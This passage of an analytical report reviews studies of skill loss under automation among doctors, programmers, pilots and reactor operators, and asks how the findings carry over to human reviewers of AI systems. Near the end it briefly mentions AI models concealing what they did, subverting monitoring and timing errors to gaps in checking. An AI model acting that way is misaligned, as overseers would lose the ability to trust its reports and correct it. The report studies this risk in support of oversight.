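Henry and East (2026) raised a sharper objection in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They noticed that doctors in the Japanese study found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the patients they examined without AI. One possible explanation is that the detector draws attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. Okumura's team reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). They argued that these cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across, were too big for a detector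 to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients had more likely differed in some way the matching had missed.

This is a reasonable defence, but it weakens the main finding. If the matching missed a difference that large, the patients may also have changed over the three years in ways that concealed a decline. The team also concedes that the doctors switched between rooms with and without AI throughout, which makes it hard to separate the detector's direct effect from anything the doctors learned from it. The dispute matters when judging AI reviewers by how many problems they find, because a reviewer whose checker flags dozens of formatting errors could report more findings than before and still miss a fault that invalidates the test.

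The three studies of practising doctors disagree, and none is strong enough to settle the question. The two that found no decline are larger and followed doctors for longer, and one of them was a planned trial. A severe loss of skill therefore looks unlikely among experienced doctors who still do some of their work unaided, but a modest loss remains possible, perhaps limited to the growths that are hardest to see. Doctors who always work with the detector for years might lose more skill, but nobody in the three studies worked that way for long.

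### Results with the tool on

Most studies of professionals measure how well they perform while using the tool, so they provide little evidence of unaided skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI detector and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not.

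Budzyń and colleagues suspected that earlier trials may have overstated how much AI helps. In most of them, the same doctors worked with and without AI, so if AI had made their unaided work worse, it would have looked more helpful than it was. The American comparison avoids this problem because the doctors at the control hospitals had no detector. It still found a benefit, about half the eight-point gain in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials. An editorial published with the American study warned that a detector could hide a trainee's lack of skill until somebody takes the detector away.

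Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. But smaller studies that Sánchez reviewed found automation bias in skilled people. People reading scans became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

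Help with open-ended reasoning may be harder to use. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Judging the seriousness of a fault in an evaluation is probably more like diagnosis than like spotting a growth on a screen, so a reviewer may fail to benefit from good advice, and may also follow bad advice. However, GPT-4 is several generations old, and people may have learned to use such tools better since the trial.

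### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when they do a new task with AI. Shen did the work through a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin is employed. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that work on one task while another waits. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

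All participants first did a short warm-up exercise without AI. They then had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full, correct solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, what a piece of code does and finding errors. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that asked people to write code, because syntax errors are easy to fix with a search.

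The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged about 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large about 1% of the time. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) Participants with the assistant weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. All of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time.

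The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Experienced engineers in Anthropic's staff survey said they had built their judgement in the same way. The researchers had not committed to the breakdown by question type in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap. It still matters for oversight because a reviewer who inspects a harness needs debugging skills to find out why something went wrong.

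People without AI also scored higher on average at every level of coding experience, including seven years or more. General experience may therefore not protect a senior engineer who has to learn something new while using an AI tool, as reviewers do with each new model.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what either group remembered a month later. People who use a library at work for weeks might catch up. The experiment also doesn't show that AI made anyone worse at what they already knew. Shen and Tamkin suspect the effect would be larger with agents, which write and edit code with little prompting, because people would spend less time thinking about what to ask.

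It was hard to keep participants from using AI. In an early pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and in the next pilot about 25% did, despite strict warnings. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check for AI use. A later pilot with 20 people found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the size of the final result, which is a good reason not to trust very small studies of this subject.

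### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and grouped the people who had the assistant by how they used it. These groups differed more from each other than people with the assistant differed from people without it.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
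| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about ideas, and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the assistant to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

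The 12 people in the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, so the other 12 AI users accounted for the whole gap between the groups. Conceptual inquiry was also nearly as fast as delegation, so learning took its users little extra time.

People who repeatedly used the assistant to debug had the worst scores and the slowest times. They were busy throughout and asked it between 5 and 15 questions each, but they asked it to solve problems rather than explain them. Their sessions might have looked the most careful. A manager would learn little about whether reviewers are thinking by counting their queries to an AI tool.

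These patterns can't show that a better way of asking causes better learning, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask about ideas may already be more curious or better programmers. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. Researchers would have to assign people to the patterns at random to find out whether the habit itself helps.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

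Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested the agents that Shen and Tamkin were worried about. They recruited 59 computer science students at two US colleges and excluded five who failed attention checks, leaving 54. Each student had 50 minutes to build a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant played on a five-by-five board. One group had an agent that edited the code directly, showed each change for approval and summarised what it had done. The other had a chatbot that could not see the code and offered only short, generic examples, so these students wrote most of the code themselves.

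The researchers did not tell the students that a test would follow. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Some questions asked which elements the code contained, and others asked what a piece of it was for or what would happen if it changed. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features with only the limited chatbot to help.

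Students who used the agent built more accurate programs and finished sooner, but they understood their programs much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did slightly better at adding features because they started from more complete programs, but this advantage reversed when the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the first version. Copying the task description into the prompt and accepting edits automatically were also associated with lower scores. Students who used the agent reported understanding less but still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

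Part of the gap is unsurprising, because people remember what they typed. A reviewer rarely needs to recall which functions a harness contains, since she can look them up. Questions about what would happen if the code changed were closest to her work, and they were the only type on which students with the agent did not clearly do worse. The comparison group also used AI, in a restricted form. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people who approve an agent's work do not know that work well than that they become worse programmers. This problem resembles the out-of-the-loop problem more than skill decay. Better summaries may not solve it, since these students already had summaries and could approve every change.

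Among students with the limited chatbot, those who had scored higher on a background quiz built better programs. With the agent, nearly everyone built a good program, and background made little difference. But in both groups, students with a stronger background understood their programs better. This is troubling for anyone who selects or supervises reviewers, because they could not have told from the finished programs alone which of the agent's users could explain their work or notice when it was wrong.

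### Gains in skill, and skill that moves elsewhere

AI can also make people better at working without it, though the evidence for this is no stronger than the evidence of harm. In the Japanese study, doctors who were already good continued to improve in examinations without the detector, and Okumura's team suggests that they had learned from it. They may have learned what to look for by seeing it mark growths they would have missed. Weaker doctors did not improve in the same way. The *Reply to Henry and East* also cites a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues, in which trainees who started out with AI detection did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. That study used existing records, so the trainees may have differed in other ways. In the planned trial in Norway, which used a similar kind of detector, the less experienced doctors kept no measurable gain after it was removed.

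Differences in how doctors used the detector's feedback may explain some of this disagreement. The detector marks a growth while the doctor is looking at the same image, so a doctor who has already searched the image can immediately compare her own judgement with the mark, while one who waits for the mark learns little from it. The programmers differed in the same way, as some asked why the assistant's code worked and others just pasted it in. This is only a guess about the doctors, because none of the three colonoscopy studies recorded how they used the marks.

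Van de Sande and colleagues raise a different objection. They accept that people lose some skills but deny that this is a problem, and call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else. A doctor using a detector may spend less effort scanning each image and more on getting the camera into the bowel's blind spots or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They compare this shift to what happened with calculators and autopilot.

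If they are right, doctors who found fewer adenomas should have become better at something else. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure most of the skills that might have improved, such as how thoroughly the doctors examined the blind spots, so their data can neither confirm nor rule this out. The comparison with calculators also supports the argument better than a comparison with most AI tools would. A calculator is almost never wrong, so people who can no longer do long division lose little. A reviewer's checker does miss faults, and she needs her own skill to catch them. Autopilot is a closer comparison, and in their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

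## What did aviation and nuclear power find, and what do they require?

Airline pilots hand most of each flight to automatic systems, but they must still be able to fly without them. Researchers have measured that ability directly by testing experienced pilots in flight simulators with the automation switched off. Nuclear power is useful mainly for its rules, which set how much recent practice a reactor operator needs to keep working. All the evidence below comes from pilots rather than people who evaluate AI systems.

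### Hand control and the thinking behind it

Four systems do much of the work in an airliner. The autopilot moves the controls, and the flight director shows pilots which control movements to make when they fly by hand. Without these two, pilots have to scan their instruments and steer. A flight management computer navigates, and an alerting system reports equipment failures. Pilots without them have to work out where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether an instrument is wrong.

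*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested pilots' hand-eye skills and thinking skills separately. It built on a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well if they had learned them thoroughly, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. Airline pilots don't stop flying, so Casner's team wanted to know whether they could keep their thinking skills by following what the automation did.

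The 16 volunteers flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and had an average of 17,844 flying hours. In the simulator, each had a copilot who carried out instructions but offered no advice, on the researchers' orders. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the needle showing distance from the course reached the end of its scale.

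By this standard, the pilots' hand control was rusty but mostly intact. Only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, the pilots missed 8% of speed targets with the autopilot on and 15 to 23% when flying by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference came after an abandoned landing, when they made more speed errors with the flight director than without it, the opposite of what a loss of basic instrument skill would cause.

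The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the computer. None of them practised this kind of navigation at work. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. All but one could tune a beacon, so nearly all remembered how to work the equipment, but only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to begin a descent they had just read aloud from the chart.

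The researchers also disabled the alerting system without telling the pilots, then introduced three instrument faults. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but many did not follow this up. Although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct, 12 of the 16 pilots followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of the 16 set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling failures in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

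Attention may explain some of these results. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have stopped following the automation and lost the skill as a result. That is plausible, but weaker pilots may also find it harder to concentrate, and 16 people are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

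A bigger limitation is that the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that regularly navigated without the computer, so they could not tell how many of the errors came from lost skill. The contrast between manual and mental skills also depends on the error limits, and the 300-foot limit is generous. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, still call aviation the best-established template for skill loss under automation, and cite only this study for that claim.

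### Recent practice and total experience

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Ebbatson asked whether pilots' recent practice or total experience better predicted how well they flew by hand. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline just after their regular licence check. Each flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down, using only basic instruments, and then had to abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway. He and his colleagues published the main results in a journal in 2010.

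Examiners rated the manual skills of 78% of the pilots as desirable and those of the other 22% as tolerable but notably weaker. None of the pilots had failed the licence check, so a pass evidently covered a wide range of ability. In a questionnaire, 77% said flying highly automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse.

The number of manual approaches a pilot had flown in the past month predicted performance, while total flying hours did not predict any measure of it. After Ebbatson allowed for total hours, pilots with more recent manual approaches held their speed more steadily on the way down. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in recent practice would account for about a fifth of the variation in that measure.

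Across 74 measures of performance, Ebbatson found 12 significant results for recent manual approaches and six for manual hours over a whole career. Chance alone would have produced about four. This is a rough check because many of the measures overlap, but it supports his conclusion that recent practice matters more than career hours.

The link between practice and skill doesn't show which causes the other. The pilots had flown an average of 25 flights in the past month but only three manual approaches, and some had flown no manual approaches at all. This was partly their own choice. In interviews, pilots described a "catch 22" in which switching off the automation risked straying outside the airline's limits, but leaving it on let their skills decay. Pilots who already fly well have less to fear from switching it off, so skill may lead to practice as well as practice to skill.

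*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reduced this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them very different amounts of practice. A European airline's rostering department randomly selected 126 pilots from its short-haul and long-haul fleets. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the four groups.

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Total flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
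|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

In the study, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind and low cloud. The pilots then had to watch two needles to follow the radio beam to the runway. Whether they flew long-haul or short-haul was the strongest predictor of how closely they followed it, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice also predicted accuracy better than total hours, hours on that type of aircraft or time since flight school. Because the long-haul first officers were younger than the short-haul captains and had left flight school more recently, the researchers could partly separate the effects of lack of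 practice and age.

Haslbeck and colleagues could not rule out that the aircraft explained some of the difference between short-haul and long-haul pilots. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is more than four times heavier. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, so the aircraft may explain little of the difference. The study also found that long-haul pilots more often left small sideways deviations uncorrected (47% against 35%). Leaving small errors alone saves effort, and a good pilot may do it deliberately, so a larger average deviation isn't always a sign of less skill.

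Some pilots fell short of the licensing standard, which is harder to dismiss as a matter of style. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) covers 57 pilots, who were probably among the same 126. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains exceeded the standard's limit of one dot of deviation on the display, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers.

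The two groups' last two simulator sessions had also differed. The first officers had reportedly practised manual flying, while the captains had spent more time on command decisions. Haslbeck and his co-authors attribute the difference in accuracy to everyday flying because both groups' training covers the same content over longer periods. But if recent practice matters as much as they believe, those two sessions could also have contributed to the difference.

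Manual flying also seems to have been weak in the United States. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, the pilots also rated themselves more highly than their flying justified. This is consistent with 77% of Ebbatson's pilots thinking they had got worse, since a person can notice a decline and still underestimate it.

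### Reconciling the two results

Casner and colleagues found control skills mostly intact, but Haslbeck and Hoermann found them eroded. Differences in how much the pilots practiced probably don't explain the conflicting results. The 747-400 is a long-haul aircraft, so Casner's volunteers may have landed about as rarely as the long-haul crews in Haslbeck and Hoermann's European study.

The two teams measured different sizes of error. Haslbeck and Hoermann recorded how far each pilot was from the ideal path throughout the approach, while Casner's team counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Among the 57 pilots, the long-haul captains' worst deviation above the ideal descent path averaged 0.80 dots, compared with 0.48 for the short-haul first officers. That is a clear loss of precision, but their average was still within the one-dot limit, and Casner's team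 would not have counted it as an error.

Casner compared each pilot's manual flying with the same pilot's flying under automation. That shows whether a pilot can manage without help, but not whether the pilot flies less accurately than someone who practises every day, which Haslbeck and Hoermann tested.

How the pilots were chosen may also have affected the results. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues warn that skilled pilots are more likely to volunteer for an experiment on manual flying. Casner's pilots were all volunteers, while the European airline scheduled its pilots for the test as part of their duties.

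Both results can therefore be right about most pilots, who lose precision without losing control. But "largely intact" is too generous for the seven captains who exceeded the licensing limit, and Casner's sample of 16 volunteers could easily have missed such pilots. The European study can't support Casner's other conclusion, that thinking skills suffer more, because its pilots only had to follow two needles. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from Casner's 16 pilots and the 1971 experiment.

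### The Asiana crash at San Francisco

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, came in too low at San Francisco and hit a sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the official account, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, in 2014.

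The crew were making a visual approach, in which pilots judge their descent largely by looking at the runway. The NTSB found that they mismanaged the descent and that the pilot flying accidentally switched off automatic speed control. Neither pilot monitored the speed adequately, and they were slow to abandon the landing after realising they were too low and outside the speed limits. According to the NTSB investigators' presentation, the second pilot called "speed" at a height of 90 feet. He added power, but it was too late for the aircraft to climb away.

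Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The pilot flying had never made a visual approach in a real plane without the usual electronic guidance on the descent path, and his simulator practice had been unlike the situation he faced. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (AIN, 2014). The NTSB recommended that Asiana give its pilots more manual flying, in training and on ordinary flights.

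The pilot may never have had the manual skill that this approach required. If so, the case was closer to never-skilling than to skill decay. He also misunderstood how the automation controlled speed, which more hand flying might not have corrected. The NTSB listed other contributing factors, including Boeing's poor documentation of the automatic systems. According to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*, the NTSB said that the pilots' certification and qualification "were not factors in the accident".

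Investigators can't determine from the crash how much difference more practice would have made, because they can't rerun the approach with a better-practised pilot. The crash is also weak evidence of how common the problem is, because other crews trained under the same policy landed safely, and investigators rarely study uneventful landings in the same detail.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 raises the same difficulty. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. Their situation resembled Casner's third instrument fault, when most of the pilots set off the stall warning. But BEA (2012), the report summary from France's accident investigator, lists an absence of training in manual flying at high altitude, so these pilots too may never have learned the skill they lacked. Well-practised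 pilots can also be startled, and FlightGlobal reported that the investigators thought shock at the disconnection could explain the pilot's excessive control movements.

### Encouragement without measurement

In January 2013, before the Asiana crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, issued an alert citing an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. According to Gan and Gan, the FAA reasoned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skill. Later that year, a working group of government and industry also recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise.

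Neither document set a minimum amount of practice. An airline could follow the advice by allowing pilots to switch off the autopilot in good weather, and a pilot who never did so would still comply. In Ebbatson's data, the number of manual approaches that pilots at the same airline had flown in a month ranged from zero to ten.

A 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also kept up their manual flying. It also found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, although the FAA had encouraged more practice three years earlier. In 2022, the FAA published broader guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path, which includes manual flying. Like the earlier encouragement, this guidance is advisory and does not require a set amount of practice.

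The flight data that could show how much pilots practise flying by hand may also discourage them from practising. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade publisher's report, describes pilots who avoid manual flying because they fear that their airline's flight data monitoring will flag them. Airlines use this monitoring to detect unsafe flying, and a rusty pilot who practises is more likely to trigger it. The report also states that 30% of pilots at one large airline made excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. It does not compare them with pilots who practise more, so the figure shows a handling problem but not its cause.

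### Rules on recent practice

Regulators set minimums for some kinds of practice. A recency rule requires people to have performed a task within a set period to remain qualified. Under the US rule, as Gan and Gan describe it, airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly.

The limits for other pilots are looser. According to Casner and colleagues, a US pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly in good visibility without passengers, but loses the right to fly by instruments after six months. They think early research on forgetting influenced this difference, since instrument flying demands more thought and thinking skills fade sooner.

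The rules for reactor operators require far more practice. To keep a licence active in the United States, an operator must perform the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. That comes to 56 or 60 hours, roughly a tenth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift duties under supervision before working alone again.

They must also pass an operating test every year, whether or not they have kept up their shifts. Their continuing training, called requalification, includes practicing specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. Gan and Gan cite these requirements as an example of a regulator going beyond encouragement.

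The aviation rule requires three recent landings but doesn't count how long the pilot flew by hand before each one, so a pilot who disconnects the autopilot shortly before touchdown gets the same credit as one who flies the whole approach manually. The reactor rule counts hours at work, and an operator can complete all 60 without anything going wrong. Bainbridge's objection to monitoring as a form of practice applies to those hours, and the simulator exercises and yearly test are meant to provide the practice they may lack.

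### Whether the rules preserve skill

In both Ebbatson's study and the European one, recent practice predicted pilots' manual flying better than total experience did, which supports the idea behind recency rules. The research doesn't support the specific minimums those rules set, because none of these studies compared people who worked under different minimums or followed the same people as their practice rose or fell.

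The European results suggest that the US minimum of three landings in 90 days is too low. At the rate they reported for the previous month, the long-haul first officers would make about seven landings in 90 days and the long-haul captains about ten. Both groups would meet the US rule on average, yet they flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots, and about a quarter of the captains tested in the smaller study exceeded the licensing limit. The rule may still help by keeping out pilots who have not landed for months, but a pilot can meet it and still be out of practice at flying a whole approach by hand.

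Simulator sessions had not prevented this. All 57 pilots in the smaller study had four sessions a year, compared with the one yearly test that reactor operators take. The sessions may have included too little manual flying, particularly for the captains. In Casner's study, training on instrument faults made no visible difference, though this finding relied on the pilots' own accounts of what they had practised. An annual drill could also fail to prepare operators if they rehearse a list of specified events and then face a fault that isn't on it.

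The evidence is even thinner for reactor operators. Vlasblom and colleagues' review of safety-critical professions included no studies from nuclear power. The reactor rules look better designed than the landing rule because they combine regular work, practice of rare events and a test. Good safety at nuclear plants would not confirm this judgement, because equipment, procedures and other staff also prevent accidents.

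Unlike a recency rule that only counts shifts or landings, the yearly operating test can identify an operator who has done all the required work and still can't do the job. But a pass only shows that the operator met the standard on that day. Ebbatson's pilots had all just passed their licence check, yet the examiners who watched them fly without automation rated more than a fifth of them as notably weaker.

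## How far do those findings carry over to AI oversight?

Nobody has run the equivalent of these simulator studies on oversight staff, so any claim that the lessons from aviation and nuclear power apply to them rests on how similar the jobs are. Oversight staff presumably forget unused skills much as other people do. The same remedies are less certain to help them, because a remedy's effect depends on features of the job, such as how soon a mistake becomes obvious.

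For a pilot, the autopilot is both the tool that takes away practice and the system to watch. An AI reviewer deals with two systems, the model she is evaluating and the automated checker that helps her evaluate it, and this difference affects the whole comparison. Either system can go wrong while the other works.

| Feature | Pilots and reactor operators | AI oversight staff | Effect on the analogy |
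|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of skill | Procedures and diagnosis, plus hand control for pilots | Procedures and diagnosis, with almost no skilled movement | Strengthens it for thinking skills, weakens it for hand flying |
| Time to decide | Sometimes seconds | Usually hours to weeks | Weakens it |
| Failures of the tool | Rare, and often with a warning | Probably more frequent, and often silent | Weakens it, and leaves reviewers worse off |
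| Right answer known afterwards | Usually, and soon | Often never | Weakens it, and leaves reviewers worse off |
| Realistic simulators | Yes, and training relies on them | No recognised equivalent, though old evaluations could serve | Weakens it for now |
| Pace of change in the system being watched | Years or decades | Months | Weakens it |
| Misleading account of itself | Instruments fail, but not strategically | A model may conceal what it did | Weakens it, and leaves reviewers worse off |
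| Licensing body | Yes, for each pilot or operator | None for individuals | Weakens it |

### What the differences change

Most of the research on pilots measured how accurately they fly by hand, a skill with no counterpart in a reviewer's work. Navigating without the computer and working out which instrument is wrong are much closer to reading transcripts and debugging a harness, but the evidence on those two piloting skills is thin and comes mainly from Casner's 16 volunteers.

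Reviewers usually have far more time than pilots. The Asiana crew reacted to their low speed too late to recover, whereas a reviewer who finds an odd transcript can ask a colleague or return to it the next day. Gaube and colleagues define oversight to include both time-critical decisions and slower, more deliberate ones. The comparison with pilots is closer for staff who watch AI agents at work, and may have to stop one, than for staff who review finished evaluations.

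A reviewer may not know when her tool has failed. The crew of Air France Flight 447 knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but a transcript looks the same whether a checker was right or wrong to pass it. Gan and Gan give the example of code that compiles even though the security scanner failed to analyse it, so work continues without the check. Such failures may be common. Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents, although other checks had already missed those bugs, so they were probably harder than average to find. Bainbridge thought that frequent alarms at least keep operators in practice, but a checker that often fails silently doesn't give reviewers that practice.

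Reviewers of AI systems also get little feedback on their decisions. A pilot who misjudges a descent usually finds out within minutes, but a reviewer who approves a model may never learn whether she was right. If no harm follows, the model may have been safe, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, and a year without incidents would not settle the disagreement. A reviewer may therefore learn less from an hour of unaided practice on live cases than a pilot learns from an hour of hand flying.

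The lack of simulators should be easier to fix. A trainer could give reviewers an old evaluation with a known fault, together with the original logs and code. This would be close to the real task, which reviewers also do on a screen. But the cases would go out of date, and someone would have to keep replacing them.

As models change, overseers face a problem that practice can't solve. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that human experts score about 65% on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. The best GPT-4 result was 39% in late 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% by 2026. The article notes that the comparison is not perfectly clean, but the gap is wide. Regaining a lost skill is enough for a pilot, but a reviewer who regains all her old knowledge of chemistry may still know less than the model whose answers she is checking. Gaube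 and colleagues add that AI systems are opaque, act with growing independence and reach users after shorter development cycles, which makes it hard to identify the skills overseers need.

Finally, a model that summarises its own work might leave out the part that matters, whereas a faulty altimeter doesn't conceal its fault. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois law requires developers to report any model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert their monitoring outside a test designed to provoke it, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Gan and Gan mention that their work could apply to AI safety, where errors might be timed to coincide with an interruption in checking. Aviation has no precedent for such timing, because mechanical faults occur whether or not the pilot is in practice. A second AI model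 may not help much as a checker if it comes from the same developer and shares the first model's weaknesses, so human skill that is independent of both could be more valuable than it is in a cockpit.

### A verdict on each lesson

The claim that thinking skills fade before routine ones carries over as a warning, but a manager can't use it to choose which skills to protect, because nearly all of a reviewer's work is cognitive. The manager would need to know whether reviewers lose the ability to diagnose problems before they forget fixed procedures, and the findings on that conflict. The finding that fluency with equipment is poor evidence of judgement does carry over. Nearly all of Casner's pilots could work the radio equipment, but they still navigated badly. Similarly, a reviewer may run the harness smoothly and still not notice that a result makes no sense.

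Recent practice probably matters more than total experience for reviewers, perhaps by a wider margin than for pilots, because reviewers' old experience also goes out of date as models change. Long coding experience didn't seem to protect the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment either. But pilots showed the advantage of recent practice on a task they had performed many times, and diagnosis depends more on remembering unusual cases. A veteran who has seen a rare fault once may recognise it years later, so a junior who reads transcripts daily isn't necessarily a better reviewer than a veteran who no longer reads them.

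The 2016 audit of the Federal Aviation Administration showed that the agency couldn't tell whether its advice on manual flying had worked. It didn't show that the advice had failed, so "encouragement without measurement fails" is slightly too strong even for aviation. The audit's lesson carries over to AI oversight almost completely, because it is about how organisations behave rather than about a particular skill. AI companies may also be more tempted to skip practice. Gan and Gan point out that manual work is slower than full automation and gets less done, and that an organisation in their model can let skill decline even though it foresees the loss. Practice should at least be easy to measure for a company that already records who opened which transcript and with which tools.

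Neither aviation nor nuclear power has established that minimum hours work, so AI oversight can't take that lesson from them. Hours would also be a worse measure for reviewers than for pilots or plant operators, because a reviewer could read ordinary transcripts for 60 hours without coming across a serious fault, or could miss one and never find out. The US landing rule applies separately to each type of aircraft, and under an equivalent rule for reviewers, the count might have to restart with every new model. An organisation that still wants a minimum would do better to count completed cases in which somebody knows the right answer.

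### The case that the analogy misleads

The World Economic Forum article says that people who work with AI need structured practice without it, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". This overstates what US law requires of pilots, since the rule on recent landings doesn't depend on how long they flew by hand. A critic could also reject the comparison altogether.

On this view, pilots need skills ready for immediate use because they can't stop the aircraft while they consult a manual. Reviewers have time to look up a statistical test, rerun an evaluation or spend a week relearning how the harness works, and people relearn old skills quickly. Their task also changes with every model, so a company that drills its staff on last year's transcripts may be preserving a skill nobody needs and using time they could have spent on the new system. If so, oversight is more like research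 than flying, and researchers don't do yearly exercises without their software.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes control when a system fails, from error detection, in which a person notices inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. Reviewers of finished evaluations rarely face a sudden handover, so findings about emergencies apply less to them, and there is little reason to train them to take over quickly.

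The objection is much weaker for error detection, because a reviewer looks something up only once she suspects a problem. The reviewer who found that nine transcripts stopped at the ten-minute mark had plenty of time to investigate, but she did so only because she had noticed the pattern. Most of Casner's pilots remarked on the faulty altimeter and still followed it, so noticing a problem is sometimes not enough. Relearning also takes time that a team may not have before a release.

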